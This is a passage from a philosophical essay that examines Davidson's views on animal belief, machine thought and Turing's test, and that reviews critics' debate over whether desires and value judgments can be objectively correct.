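The case makes it harder to defend the claim that only language can provide the concept of belief, which was already the weakest part of Davidson's argument. He thought conversation was enough to provide it because two people can disagree only if they are thinking about the same things. People who understand each other therefore already have the idea of a world that does not depend on what either believes. He also needed to show that nothing except conversation would do, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show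 this." Instead of a proof, he offered the comparison with a man bolted to the earth.

### What does it take to have the concept of belief?

Roskies grants that other animals have no language in Davidson's sense. Her main objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean three things, and that whichever meaning Davidson chooses, one of his premises is false.

| What a creature with the concept must be able to do | Evidence that Roskies cites | Premise that she thinks fails |
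|---|---|---|
| Understand that others can have false beliefs | Children of two and three have beliefs and desires but fail the usual test of this ability | Belief requires the concept of belief |
| Grasp that the world may differ from how it seems | Infants look longer at results that do not fit what they have seen | The concept requires language |
| Credit others with mental states of some kind | Low-ranking chimpanzees approach food that a dominant male cannot see | The concept requires language |

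In the usual test of false belief, a child watches a character put something in one place and leave the room. Someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. Most children answer correctly only from about age four. Yet a two-year-old who says "I want the green monkey!" plainly wants something. Some psychologists think the test is too hard for reasons unrelated to belief, and that infants of fifteen months pass a nonverbal version. If they are right, children have the concept of belief before they have much language, and Davidson's argument fails at a different premise. Roskies acknowledges that recent work by the psychologist Susan Carey has raised doubts about how to interpret some of these studies.

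Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest that he meant something less demanding, a grasp that things may not be as one takes them to be. Against this version, Roskies cites an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Infants as young as five months watched a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes the longer look as a sign of surprise. She argues that the infants must have expected two toys, compared this expectation with what they saw, and given priority to what they saw. Monkeys and apes also look longer when something violates their expectations.

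Davidson could reply that the infants are startled rather than surprised. A longer look shows that something did not fit, but it does not show that the infant judged its earlier expectation to be false. A machine that compared its predictions with a camera's picture and corrected them when they failed would also satisfy Roskies's description, and few people would say that it grasps the difference between appearance and reality. But if an infant can expect two toys, see one and change its expectation without thinking about its own expectations, it seems to have a belief without the concept of belief. Davidson would need some reason other than surprise for denying that the expectation is a belief.

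Crediting others with mental states takes more than a grasp of the difference between appearance and reality, but less than an understanding of false belief. Roskies's evidence that animals can do this is that, when a dominant male is present, a low-ranking animal will go for food only if the male cannot see it. (She calls the animals rhesus monkeys, but the study she cites, by Brian Hare and colleagues, was about chimpanzees.) A stricter test would require animals to credit others with beliefs in particular. Roskies says that there was no compelling evidence that they do, and that they might need language for it. She adds that Davidson gave no reason why having a belief should depend on being able to attribute beliefs to others.

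She concludes that the argument seems convincing because its readers change what they mean by "the concept of belief" between its two steps. They first take it to be the simple idea that things may not be as they seem, and so accept that belief requires it. They then take it to be a full theory of other minds, and so accept that it requires language.

Roskies also asks why an interpreter should need speech before she begins. The woman at the window worked out what a stranger thought and wanted although he said nothing, and Davidson would not have denied that a silent man has beliefs. Roskies argues that sensible behaviour can be good evidence of belief without being conclusive, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease even though some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes. Davidson would answer that the silent man could speak, and that a single thought requires a very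 complex pattern of actual and possible behaviour. He believed that only speakers have such a pattern, but this is what he was trying to establish.

The philosopher Ulrike Pompe-Alama, in a commentary on Roskies, doubted that language has a central role even in human higher thought. Roskies (2015) replied in *Thought, Language, and Inner Speech* that language certainly has a central role when people use it, but that nobody yet knows how far this role extends. Roskies also complained that Davidson was unclear about whether people think in language. In 1982 Davidson had at least denied that every thought needs a sentence to express it, and claimed only that a thinker must be able to express many thoughts and understand other speakers.

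### Do apes expect others to be wrong?

When Roskies wrote in 2015, experiments suggested that chimpanzees can tell whether another animal knows something, but not whether it has a false belief. A year later Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported in *Science* that great apes anticipate the actions of someone with a false belief. They showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and used a camera to track where the apes looked. In one film, a person in an ape costume attacks a man and then hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The attacker leaves while the man is away, and the man then returns to search. Both haystacks are now empty, so the apes could not succeed by looking at the attacker's real hiding place. The researchers also varied which haystack the man had last seen the attacker enter, so always looking at the first or the last hiding place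 would not work either.

As the man approached, 30 apes looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he wrongly thought the attacker was. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. In a second film, the attacker hid a stolen object in one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box, 17 looked first at the one where the man would expect to find the object. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in sixty.

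The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might be responding to colours and movements in the films rather than to anything about the man's mind. Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing the actors with moving shapes, and the apes no longer favoured the predicted place. In 2019 Kano and colleagues let some apes examine an opaque barrier and others a barrier that looked the same from a distance but was transparent close up. All the apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had examined the opaque barrier expected him to search in the wrong place. This makes it less likely that the apes were following a simple rule about how people behave, because both groups saw the same behaviour.

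The evidence is still thin. The three studies come from overlapping groups of researchers and rely on where apes look. In a test published in 1999, apes failed to choose the correct container when they had to take someone's false belief into account. Looking ahead has also proved an unreliable measure in young children. In 2021 two laboratories, working with researchers from the original study, could not replicate a well-known 2007 finding that two-year-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person will search.

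If the apes do expect the man to be wrong, that is evidence against Davidson's claim that the concept of belief requires language, but not against his claim that having beliefs requires that concept, because apes that understood false belief would have it. If later experiments showed that apes do not understand false belief, that would not help Davidson much, since an ape might have many beliefs and no idea that anyone else has them. Davidson could also reply to the positive result that an ape may only need to keep track of what the man has seen to predict where he will search, without thinking that he has made a false judgement. He could add that no ape in these films had to discover that it had been wrong itself.

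Davidson's argument that plain beliefs are mostly true does not depend on whether animals have beliefs. If the dog has beliefs, cats have typically caused its beliefs about cats, and by the causal premise those beliefs are mostly true. The dog is wrong about which tree the cat climbed, but right that there was a cat, that it ran and that it went up something. If Davidson accepted that animals have beliefs, his conclusion would therefore extend to them, and he would have to give up only his claim that belief requires language.

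### A robot built to survive

In "The Problem of Objectivity" (1995), Davidson asked his readers to imagine designing a robot that has to survive bad weather, rough ground and enemies, and find its own energy. The robot would have sensors and defences, and it could move, handle things and learn. In his view, none of this would amount to thought. The robot could make mistakes, but only from its designers' point of view, because they built it for a purpose of their own. None of these features gives the robot any idea that how things seem can differ from how they are.

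Davidson took the same view of simple animals. An earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food; the poison merely triggered its eating. If telling things apart were enough for having concepts, tomato plants would have the concepts of day and night. Even if a creature had a kind of internal map of its surroundings, Davidson would not credit it with thought unless it had the idea that this was a map, and so could be wrong.

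Nobody designed the earthworm, but some philosophers hold that natural selection still provides a standard of error. Worms have their eating reflex because it brought their ancestors food, so it fails to do what it was selected for when it brings in poison. Davidson could accept this and still say that the worm knows nothing of the standard. Burge would answer that a creature's state can be inaccurate even if the creature has no idea of accuracy. Davidson's essay does not settle the dispute, partly because he chose to reserve the word "concept" for creatures that can recognise their own mistakes. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it cannot show that other creatures have no beliefs.

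The robot's goals raise the same difficulty as its mistakes. Suppose it has always returned to its charging point, but one day rolls into the sea instead. By Davidson's reasoning, this failure frustrates only its designers' desires, because nothing so far gives the robot desires of its own.

### The artificial man

Davidson did not think that being built rather than born prevented a machine from thinking. In "The Material Mind" (1973) he imagined an artificial man called Art, who cannot be distinguished from an ordinary person and whose makers know all about his physical workings. Davidson argued that they could not work out what Art believed or wanted from this knowledge alone. In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990) he made the same point about an imagined builder who copies a real person molecule by molecule. The builder may know everything about the copy's body without knowing what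 the copy thinks.

He explained how this could be so with a story about counting sheep. A man falling asleep counts twelve animals, including a few goats, but is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but he cannot use the list to say that goats have horns or to tell whether the next animal is a goat. Similarly, a scientist might be able to identify each of Art's thoughts as a particular event in his brain, yet have no physical description that fits all and only the thoughts about rain.

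Davidson expected this because people identify thoughts partly by how they fit together. If Art seems to say that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, but clearly believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, his interpreter should suspect that she has misunderstood him. She has to find his thoughts largely reasonable by her own standards. A physicist studying Art's brain also uses standards, such as simplicity, but does not have to find the particles reasonable.

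In the 1990 essay, Davidson also considers which features a person could lack and still think. He decided that it does not matter how an object came into being or what it is made of. If he discovered that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. Size and shape matter only if they make it too hard for others to discover what the object feels and intends. But the object must have the right kind of history. It can think about stars or squid only if its thoughts can be traced back to stars or squid. By this standard, Art on his first day would lack the history needed for thought, just as Swampman does.

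### Information in a machine

Davidson next asked what people would have to add to a computer before it could think. In his example, a computer's memory contains the fact that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. A traveller can learn this from the computer, but the computer does not know it, because it knows nothing about flights or Turin and does not know that Tuesday is a day of the week.

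Davidson distinguished between information that is represented in a system and information that the system has. A flight's departure time is represented in a computer because people can find it out from the computer's states, as they could from a printed timetable. The computer would have the information only if an interpreter could correctly credit it with the belief that the flight leaves at 8:30. To have that belief, it would also need desires and many other beliefs, about aeroplanes, cities and times.

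He made the same distinction for goals. A chess program in some sense aims at checkmate, but wanting to win at chess requires knowing what winning is in general, what a rule is and what a game is. A player's wish to win also competes with other wishes, changes with experience and may fade after too many defeats. A machine with a single goal therefore has no desires.

Davidson allowed that people could, in principle, put anything they liked into the computer's memory. But adding facts to a computer does not give it knowledge, just as adding entries to a timetable does not. A program consists of rules for turning some symbols into others, and it does not specify what the symbols stand for. Even if a designer intends a symbol to stand for Turin, it may not stand for Turin for the machine. Davidson cited Tarski's proof that a language can describe its own grammar but cannot define its own truth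 without contradiction. He took this to show that nobody can discover what a machine means by its symbols just by reading its program, but he acknowledged that it does not prove the machine means nothing by them.

### What Turing's judge cannot see

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. In the version that Davidson discusses in "Turing's Test" (1990), a judge types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. The woman tries to help the judge and the computer tries to mislead him. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would fool an average judge at least 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute interview.

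Davidson thought the competition in Turing's test was a distraction. A pebble wired up so that it never replied might get a respectable score if judges took it for an especially uncooperative woman. He therefore simplified the test by having the judge decide whether a single object was thinking.

Suppose the object answers every question in good English, and its answers make sense and fit together. The judge can conclude that it has the syntax of English right. He can also conclude that the answers depend on somebody's knowledge of English and the world, since they cannot all be accidents. But that knowledge may belong to the programmer, who knew what the words meant and gave the machine only rules for connecting them with other words. If so, only the programmer meant anything by the words. The judge cannot rule this out, because he cannot see how anything in the world affects what the machine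 types.

Some critics have accused Turing of behaviourism, the view that facts about minds are just facts about behaviour. Davidson made almost the opposite complaint. He did not object to judging a mind from the outside, but he thought Turing let the judge observe too little, and he wanted the machine to be in plain view.

| Test | What the judge can observe | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
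| Turing's test | Typed answers from a person and a machine | The machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation |
| Davidson's simplified test | Typed answers from one object | The object has the syntax right, and somebody's knowledge lies behind its answers |
| Davidson's open test | The object, its answers, and the things around it that both it and the judge can perceive | The object's words depend on things in the world in the way a speaker's words do |

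In the open test, the judge could bring a dog into the room, ask the machine what it sees, take the dog away and ask again. He could also show it a fox or a toy dog and check whether it corrects itself after a closer look. He would be doing what Kurt's interpreter did with "Es regnet". The machine, the judge and the dog would form the triangle that Davidson thought necessary for fixing what words are about and for understanding that one can be wrong. The machine would need a body with suitable senses, because it would have to respond to many of the same things as the judge, and he would have to be able to tell that it did.

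Davidson thought that a judge who watched a machine correctly name objects for only one afternoon could not tell whether it meant what it said. Engineers could give a machine sensors and a program that made it say "That's a dog" whenever a dog was in range, even if it had never encountered one before. Davidson adapted an example of Putnam's in which a man grows up among "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. The man learned the word "dog" from cogs, so when he meets his first real dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, even though an English speaker would say the same thing. Davidson concluded that a machine that has never dealt with dogs or cogs cannot mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything.

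This seldom causes trouble with people, because anyone who meets an adult English speaker can assume she learned "dog" in the usual way, from dogs and from other people who talked about them. Nobody can assume this about a machine, so the judge has to know its past or watch it long enough for it to acquire one. The machine must have learned from its own dealings with the world. Turing had also suggested building a machine with a child's mind and teaching it, but only because this might be an easier way to produce an adult mind, whereas Davidson thought a history of this kind was necessary.

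Davidson gave no rule for deciding which causal histories are good enough to give a machine thoughts about a thing, and the omission matters for any machine that gets its words from people, as today's language models do. Suppose a robot spends five years among people and dogs, learning to talk, and its makers then copy its memory into a new robot that has never met a dog. In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson required only that a thought about squid should somehow trace back to squid, and the second robot's state traces back to dogs through the first robot. But in "Turing's Test" he said that a machine might know nothing about dogs even though somebody's knowledge of dogs had played a part in its making.

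Readers who think that Swampman has thoughts will reject Davidson's demand for a history, but they can accept the rest of his criticism of Turing's test. A judge who sees only typed words has no independent way to tell whether "dog" applies to dogs or to cogs. He would have the same difficulty with a human pen pal if he could not rely on what he knows about how people learn to talk. So a machine that passes the test may mean what it types, but passing does not show that it does.

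The open test would also give the judge better evidence about desire, because he could watch what the machine seeks and avoids when it cannot have everything. If its aims competed with one another, changed with experience and weakened after repeated failure, he would have some reason to credit it with desires. But a machine could meet all these conditions even if none of the things it wanted were worth wanting.

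## The objection that desires do not answer to value, 1977–2017

Perhaps a person, like a machine, could want nothing worth wanting. Davidson's 1984 argument for shared values did not rule this out, and his critics deny that the causal premise supports the claim that desires are largely correct in the way it supports that claim about beliefs.

### Apples and rain

On Davidson's account, the rain that gives a belief about rain its content also makes the belief true. Suppose a girl wants an apple. The usual causes of this desire are hunger and the apples people have seen, smelled and eaten. These causes explain why she wants an apple rather than a pear, but they do not show that an apple is worth wanting. The objection runs as follows.

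1. The content of a plain attitude depends on what has usually caused attitudes of that kind.
2. Hunger and apples usually cause the desire for an apple.
3. These causes settle what the desire is for.
4. The desire is correct only if an apple is worth wanting.
5. The causes could settle this too only if they included an evaluative property, such as the goodness of apples.
6. Evaluative properties do not cause desires.
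7. So the causes that give a desire its content do not make it correct.

Cigarettes show the difficulty more clearly than the apple does, because apples are good to eat. Falling nicotine levels and long experience of cigarettes usually cause a smoker to want one. These causes determine what she wants as precisely as in the girl's case, but nobody would infer that cigarettes are worth wanting. Beliefs cannot go wrong in this way. If sprinklers had usually caused the belief that Kurt expresses with "Es regnet", it would have been about sprinklers, and usually true.

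Often, what a person wants is not among the causes of the desire, as with the stranger's wish to be dry. In an essay published in 2000, Davidson discussed experiments on people with brain damage. People with severe damage to the amygdala notice a sudden loud noise but do not react to it emotionally, while those with damage to the hippocampus react but fail to register what they are reacting to. Davidson accepted that the brain handles beliefs and desires separately, but pointed out that the noise causes both the belief that there is a noise and the desire that it stop. However, nothing in the example makes silence better than noise.

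### Desire as a disposition

One source of the objection is the Humean account of desire. David Hume wrote that a desire lacks "any representative quality" (quoted by Sobel and Copp), meaning that it is not a copy of anything. Modern Humeans treat a desire as a disposition to bring something about. The girl who wants an apple is disposed to do whatever she thinks will get her one, such as looking in the kitchen or climbing a tree. Dispositions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water, are neither correct nor incorrect.

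Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the best-known modern argument that desire is necessary for action. He argued that having a reason that moves one to act means having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that one tries to make the world match, and that such a state is a desire. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, summarises the Humean position as the view that a person may believe anything and still will not act without a separate desire. For example, even a firm belief that apples are good would not by itself send the girl to the kitchen.

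On this account, step 4 already concedes too much, because a desire cannot be correct under any conditions. But the account leaves normative beliefs alone. The girl may also believe that an apple would be good for her, and that belief may be true. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, accepts the Humean view of the mind and allows that a theory of value may or may not count some value judgments as true. A Humean can therefore believe in truths about value and deny only that desires get them right or wrong. (Robert Myers has since disputed this denial on Davidson's behalf.)

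Davidson was partly a Humean, since he thought that every intentional action has a desire or other pro-attitude among its causes. But he also connected desires with value judgments. Lillehammer (2007), in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, cites his remark that such judgments, at least implicit ones, may express all pro-attitudes. If wanting an apple involves judging truly that an apple would be good, the desire could be correct in a derivative sense. In 1984, however, Davidson said only that wanting something and judging it desirable can hardly be entirely independent, and he denied that there is any simple connection between them. A smoker who is trying to quit shows why he was cautious. She wants a cigarette but sincerely denies that smoking one is desirable. Davidson could say that she sees some good in it, such as relief, but it would be odd to call her desire correct for that reason.

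### Values that cause nothing

The other two sources of the objection support step 6. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher John Mackie denied that values are part of "the fabric of the world". People say that causing pain just for fun is wrong because it is cruel, and Mackie asked what in the world this "because" could stand for. An observer can detect the pain and the enjoyment, but she would need a special faculty to detect the cruelty, the wrongness and a mysterious link between them. Mackie thought that everyday value judgments all presuppose such values, and so are all false. If he was right, step 6 follows directly, because values that do not exist cannot cause anything.

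The British philosopher Simon Blackburn argued in 1985 that even if there were such values, they would explain nothing. Suppose a woman sees some boys tormenting a dog and feels disgusted. The dog's pain, the boys' laughter and her upbringing explain her disgust. Adding that the act was wrong would not explain it any better. Blackburn wrote that the values "just sit on top of the story" about how people's feelings depend on the natural features of things. Davidson notes that the American philosopher Gilbert Harman used the same argument. Blackburn held that to call a moral judgment true is to share the attitude it expresses, and he did not conclude, as Mackie did, that moral judgments are false.

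### Where is the redness of a postbox?

Davidson replied to these critics in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995). He called a judgment objective if its truth does not depend on who makes it or on that person's society or period. This definition allows what is right to vary with circumstances. In an example he took from Plato, it may be right to hand a weapon to a man surrounded by thieves and wrong to hand it to a deranged man who wants to kill himself. The definition also allows real obligations to conflict. Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot had argued that if a person is bound by two promises and can keep only one, neither obligation can be objectively valid at the expense of the other. Davidson replied that both obligations can be real, although one outweighs the other.

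Davidson rejected the question of where values are, because properties have no location. A postbox stands on a corner, but its redness is not on the corner or anywhere else, and the same is true of its weight and shape. This is a fair answer to Mackie's claim that values are not part of the fabric of the world, but Mackie could instead ask what difference the wrongness of an act makes to anything.

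Davidson's answer to Blackburn and Harman bears on that question. A property can depend entirely on others and still explain things. A leaf really is green, although its colour depends on more basic physical properties and a finished physics would not need to mention green. Colours also explain things that physics does not. For example, a driver stops because the traffic light is red, and this is a good explanation whether the lamp contains a bulb or diodes. Davidson thought the same was true of thoughts, which depend on the physical properties of people's bodies but still explain what people do.

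This refutes the general claim that properties that depend on other properties explain nothing, but it does not show that values explain things as colours do. Davidson also put his case at risk by accepting a thought experiment of R. M. Hare's. Hare imagined one world with values built into its fabric and another in which somebody has annihilated them. The people in both worlds go on caring about the same things, and Hare could see no difference between the two. Davidson used this against Mackie. He argued that if all value judgments were false, that should matter to everyone, and since it matters to nobody outside philosophy, it does not matter in philosophy either. But if people would want the same things after the values had gone, it is hard to see how the values could have caused those desires.

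A few pages later, Davidson wrote that "precious objects tend to cause us to prize them". To hold both views, he would have to say that Hare described the same world twice. On that view, nobody could remove the value of a kindness without changing something else about it, just as nobody could remove the green from a leaf without changing the leaf. Values might then cause desires as colours cause beliefs about colour, and step 6 would be false.

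The smoker would still be a problem, because things that people regularly want may not be good, whereas things that regularly look red to people in good light are red. If "desirable" just meant "regularly desired", cigarettes would be desirable and the claim that desires are mostly correct would be trivial. If it means something more, the usual causes of a desire do not guarantee that its object is desirable.

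### How people learn the word "cruel"

Davidson's main argument concerns what gives value judgments their content, but he began with grammar. In "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will", "and" joins sentences that can be true, so "I ought to visit my sick friend" must be capable of truth. Inference supports the same conclusion. If it is desirable to cure somebody's jet lag, and melatonin will cure it, then it is desirable that they take melatonin. Valid inferences preserve truth, so the premises and conclusion must be capable of truth. Davidson thought that Blackburn could not account for this, because Blackburn took calling a moral judgment true to be merely a way of endorsing it. But Mackie could accept both points, since he thought that value judgments can be true or false and that all the everyday ones are false.

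To answer Mackie, Davidson compared learning evaluative words with learning "Es regnet". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. An interpreter learns what "How brave!" and "That was wrong" mean by noticing the acts to which people apply them.
2. She can do this only if she and the speakers respond alike to many of the same features of those acts, and so share many values.
3. Two people disagree about the value of an act only if they are judging the same features of it by shared criteria. Otherwise they are talking about different things.
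4. Where they do disagree, the shared criteria settle who is right.
5. So value judgments are true or false by a standard that does not depend on the person judging.

He added that people who fully understood one another and had all the non-evaluative facts straight should agree on their basic values.

Suppose a child learns "cruel" by hearing adults apply it to someone who torments a cat or mocks a boy's stammer. If these acts give the word its meaning, they must be cruel, and Mackie cannot say that every judgment of cruelty is false. The argument is strong for words such as "cruel" and "brave", which describe an act as well as evaluate it. It is weaker for "good" and "wrong", because a person may know exactly which acts people call wrong and still doubt that there is any reason to avoid them. Mackie's puzzle was about how an act's being cruel makes it wrong, and learning the word "cruel"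 does not solve it. Lillehammer observes that Davidson's list of evaluative words does not distinguish words like "cruel" from words like "wrong".

The argument also concerns judgments rather than the desires at issue in the objection. The boys with the dog may understand the word "cruel" perfectly, judge correctly that they are being cruel, and still want to carry on.

For Davidson, the point of the shared background was to make sense of a common standard of right and wrong. He wrote, "I certainly am not saying that what we agree on is therefore true." But a shared standard of value does not show that people's desires mostly meet it, since two friends can agree on what makes a healthy diet and both eat badly.

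### How far would well-informed people agree?

Lillehammer grants Davidson's account of interpretation and asks how much agreement it guarantees. He thinks it guarantees agreement on some rather formal values, such as being consistent, taking all the evidence into account and acting on one's best judgment, because nobody could make sense of an agent who lacked them entirely. Beyond these, he finds three ways people could understand each other, know all the non-evaluative facts and still disagree, with nothing to settle who is right.

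The criteria for applying an evaluative word may themselves be evaluative. Two people may agree that whether it is right to pay a man a compliment depends on whether it will do him good, but disagree about what does a man good. People also have to extend their concepts to new cases, and there may be several reasonable ways to do so. Finally, they may dispute the criteria. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice but disagree about what makes a society just. Lillehammer argues that even if they have different concepts and are not really disagreeing, they would still have to choose which concept should guide what they do, and this choice is itself a question of value.

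Davidson's essay already contains many of these concessions. He expected agreement only on "basic" values, allowed real differences in norms within a shared framework, and thought that very difficult or unusual moral problems may have no clear answer. His definition of objectivity even covers judgments that are neither true nor false, provided that this does not vary with the judge. But as Lillehammer points out, value judgments would then count as objective even if every one were false or indeterminate, and Davidson plainly thought that many are true. In one place he claimed more than these concessions allow, writing that a difference nobody can trace to ignorance or confusion is not genuine. Disputes about abortion and income tax are common and seem to persist among intelligent people who agree on the facts. Lillehammer is right that nothing in the theory of interpretation shows that one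 side must be confused.

The formal values do little to make desires correct. The man who prefers nuclear war to peace has consistent beliefs, weighs all his evidence and does what he judges best. Lillehammer makes a similar point about Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud. Davidson's account arguably permits this desire, as long as it belongs to a coherent set of attitudes that generally respond to the world as other people take it to be. Charity prevents two people from disagreeing about everything at once, but it does not require them both to want any particular thing.

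### Agreement and realism

The French philosopher Pascal Engel doubts that the argument for beliefs carries over to desires. A person who believes that a cloud is passing over the sun must also believe something like the general truth that opaque things can block light, but a person can want an ice cream without wanting a strawberry one. Engel (2017), in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons*, concludes that an interpreter could rely only on desires that include a belief that their object is good. He then asks how people with such desires could be sure that they share criteria. It would be circular to answer that the criteria are the ones enlightened people would agree on, because the criteria were supposed to explain agreement.

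Engel also argues that Davidson would not establish realism about reasons even if the argument worked. He contrasts Davidson with Derek Parfit, who held that facts can give people decisive reasons to act whether or not those facts would move anyone. Davidson tied reasons to what a person would ideally believe or want. On Engel's reading, if reasons are facts for Davidson, they are facts because people have converged on them through interpretation.

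Davidson does not fail by his own standards if he falls short of Parfit's realism. He said that he would address whether evaluations can be correct and let the question of what exists "take care of itself". Engel's account of how reasons become facts also fits badly with Davidson's denial that agreement makes anything true. But if agreement does not make a value judgment true, something else must. Rain makes the judgment that it is raining true. Davidson offers shared criteria for value judgments, and a critic can ask whether those criteria pick out what is really worth wanting. He explains how people can have a real dispute about value, but not what would make their shared values right.

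Engel suggests that Davidson should have adopted the fitting-attitude analysis, on which a thing has value if some attitude towards it is fitting. Something is admirable, for example, if admiration fits it. A desire would then be correct if it fitted its object. Fittingness is hard to define, because an attitude can be unfitting even when someone has a good reason to hold it. An employee who wants a promotion has a good reason to admire the boss's tie, but the tie may be ugly and not admirable. Engel thinks that defenders of the analysis should define a fitting attitude in terms that are already normative, as the attitude that a thing requires. He accepts that this does not explain value and concludes that it would have left Davidson close to his original position. It would also leave the objection unanswered, because it does not make a desire's fittingness one of the causes that give the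 desire its content.

### Reasonable desires without correct ones

David Lewis thought that an interpreter could rule out absurd desires without assuming that any desire is correct. Lillehammer quotes Lewis as calling a Davidsonian view of mind and value "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis explained why interpreters need his own, weaker rule.

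Lewis showed that a perverse interpretation can make sense of everything a person does. Suppose a man sends money to a distant village and never learns what becomes of it. It may buy food for the villagers or weapons that somebody uses to kill them. His experience and behaviour are the same in both cases.

| What happens to the money | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
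| It feeds the villagers | Probability 0.9, value 10 | Probability 0.1, value −20 |
| It pays for killing them | Probability 0.1, value −20 | Probability 0.9, value 10 |
| Expected value of sending it | 9 − 2 = 7 | −2 + 9 = 7 |

If keeping the money is worth 0 to him, both interpretations explain why he sends it. On the first, he expects to feed the villagers and wants to, while on the second, he expects to have them killed and wants that. Asking him won't show which interpretation is right, because Lewis's interpreter has to work out what his words mean from his beliefs and desires.

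Lewis relied on charity, as in 1974, to exclude the second interpretation. Charity favours attitudes that the interpreter would consider reasonable for someone who had lived the man's life. Lewis's new example was a basic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. An interpreter should credit a person with a basic desire to live long, but not with a basic desire to live long unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Nor should she attribute a basic desire for a saucer of mud. If a man asks for one, she should look for a further purpose, such as testing clay for a pot.

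Lewis held that part of what it is to have a particular belief or desire is to be in a state to which the best interpretation assigns that content. If he was right, it is no accident that most of people's basic desires are ones that others can find reasonable. Lewis can say this without claiming, for example, that a long life is good or that its goodness causes anyone to want it. Humeans, Mackie and Blackburn can all accept the rule, because "reasonable" here describes what interpreters would think of the desire.

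Lewis's best-developed explanation of the rule does not exclude bad desires, though. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really resemble one another, and that interpreters should prefer contents built from natural properties. This counts against the desire about Mondays, which is an artificial patchwork, but not against wanting an early death or a massacre, which are no more artificial than a long life or a meal. To exclude the perverse interpretation of the man who sends money, the interpreter must also presume that people have reasonable basic values, and Lewis said much less about where that presumption comes from.

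The presumption can also give way to evidence. Lewis illustrated this with an odd rule of arithmetic that matches addition for small numbers and gives the answer 5 for large ones. Someone working through sums normally intends to add, but a person who announced a plan to tease philosophers by following the odd rule could intend to follow it. Similarly, if a man gave up his savings for saucers of mud, did nothing with them and wanted more, we would eventually have to conclude that he wanted mud for its own sake. The man who prefers nuclear war could do so much to bring one about that no kinder interpretation fitted. An interpreter following Lewis's rule of interpretation would then attribute that desire to him, and the rule gives no reason to call the desire a mistake.

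## Whether desires can be correct after all, 2002–2026

Some of Davidson's readers think that the man who prefers nuclear war to peace has made a mistake, whereas Lewis thinks he only has a very strange desire. These readers keep Davidson's account of how attitudes get their content but revise the account of what a desire is. Myers (2020) defends the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, having developed it in earlier papers and in his half of the 2016 book with Verheggen. He argues that evaluative properties do cause people's beliefs about value and, through those beliefs, their desires.

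### Two Humean doctrines

Myers's "Desires and Normative Truths" (2012) starts from an argument that there are no truths about what people have reason to do, according to a summary in York University's *Publications*.

1. There are truths about what people have reason to do only if the states that move people to act can be correct or incorrect.
2. The states that move people to act are desires, and desires are not a kind of belief.
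3. A desire to do something is, at bottom, a disposition to act in whatever ways one believes will increase one's chances of doing it.
4. Someone with such a disposition is not thereby trying to get their reasons right, so the disposition is neither correct nor incorrect.
5. Therefore there are no truths about what people have reason to do.

Many philosophers who want to avoid this conclusion reject step 1 or step 2, but Myers rejects step 3. He points out that "Humean" covers two doctrines that philosophers usually accept together. These are the Humean theory of motivation, that beliefs never move anyone to act without a pro-attitude, and the Humean account of pro-attitudes, which is step 3. Myers keeps the theory of motivation, as he thinks Davidson did, and drops the account of pro-attitudes.

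Myers's main example is a woman who wants to win at chess. On the Humean account, she should be disposed to do anything she thinks will help her win, such as playing only weak opponents or unnerving strong ones. Myers thinks she may not be even slightly inclined to do either. She believes winning is worth trying for only because it develops certain skills, and neither method would develop them. Her desire disposes her to act only in ways that serve the reasons she thinks she has for trying to win.

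Myers claims that a person's pro-attitudes, taken together, "aim, as a system, to get normative matters right", though some desires may not depend on a normative belief in this way. People mostly want what they believe they have reason to want, and a desire that departs from those beliefs is a lapse. If triangulation also makes most of their normative beliefs true, most of their desires will be correct. This argument has more steps than the one for beliefs about rain, because an apple's goodness would have to cause a true belief that apples are good, and the girl's desire would then have to follow that belief.

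### Weighing desires at the chessboard

Ludwig doubts that any modern philosopher of action accepts the simple account in step 3. People have many desires, some of which conflict. In the version of the Humean account that he takes from decision theory, each desire only contributes to an action's expected value, and a rational person forms an intention to perform the action with the highest expected value.

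Suppose that the chess player gives developing her skills a value of 10 and winning a value of 2.

| | Chance of developing her skills | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plays a fair game | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 + 0.8 = 8.8 |
| She unnerves her opponent | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 |

Ludwig holds that being disposed to act is intending to act, so she has no disposition to unnerve anybody, since she plays fairly. Her belief that the skills are worth having only expresses the fact that she wants them, so it does not guide her desire from outside.

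Ludwig can also explain why people change their minds about what they want. If the chess player learns that fair games do little for her skills, their expected value falls and she may give up chess. She was mistaken about the value of playing only because she was mistaken about its effects. Reasoning can lead her to give up one preference only by starting from others, and nothing could make her most basic preferences correct or incorrect.

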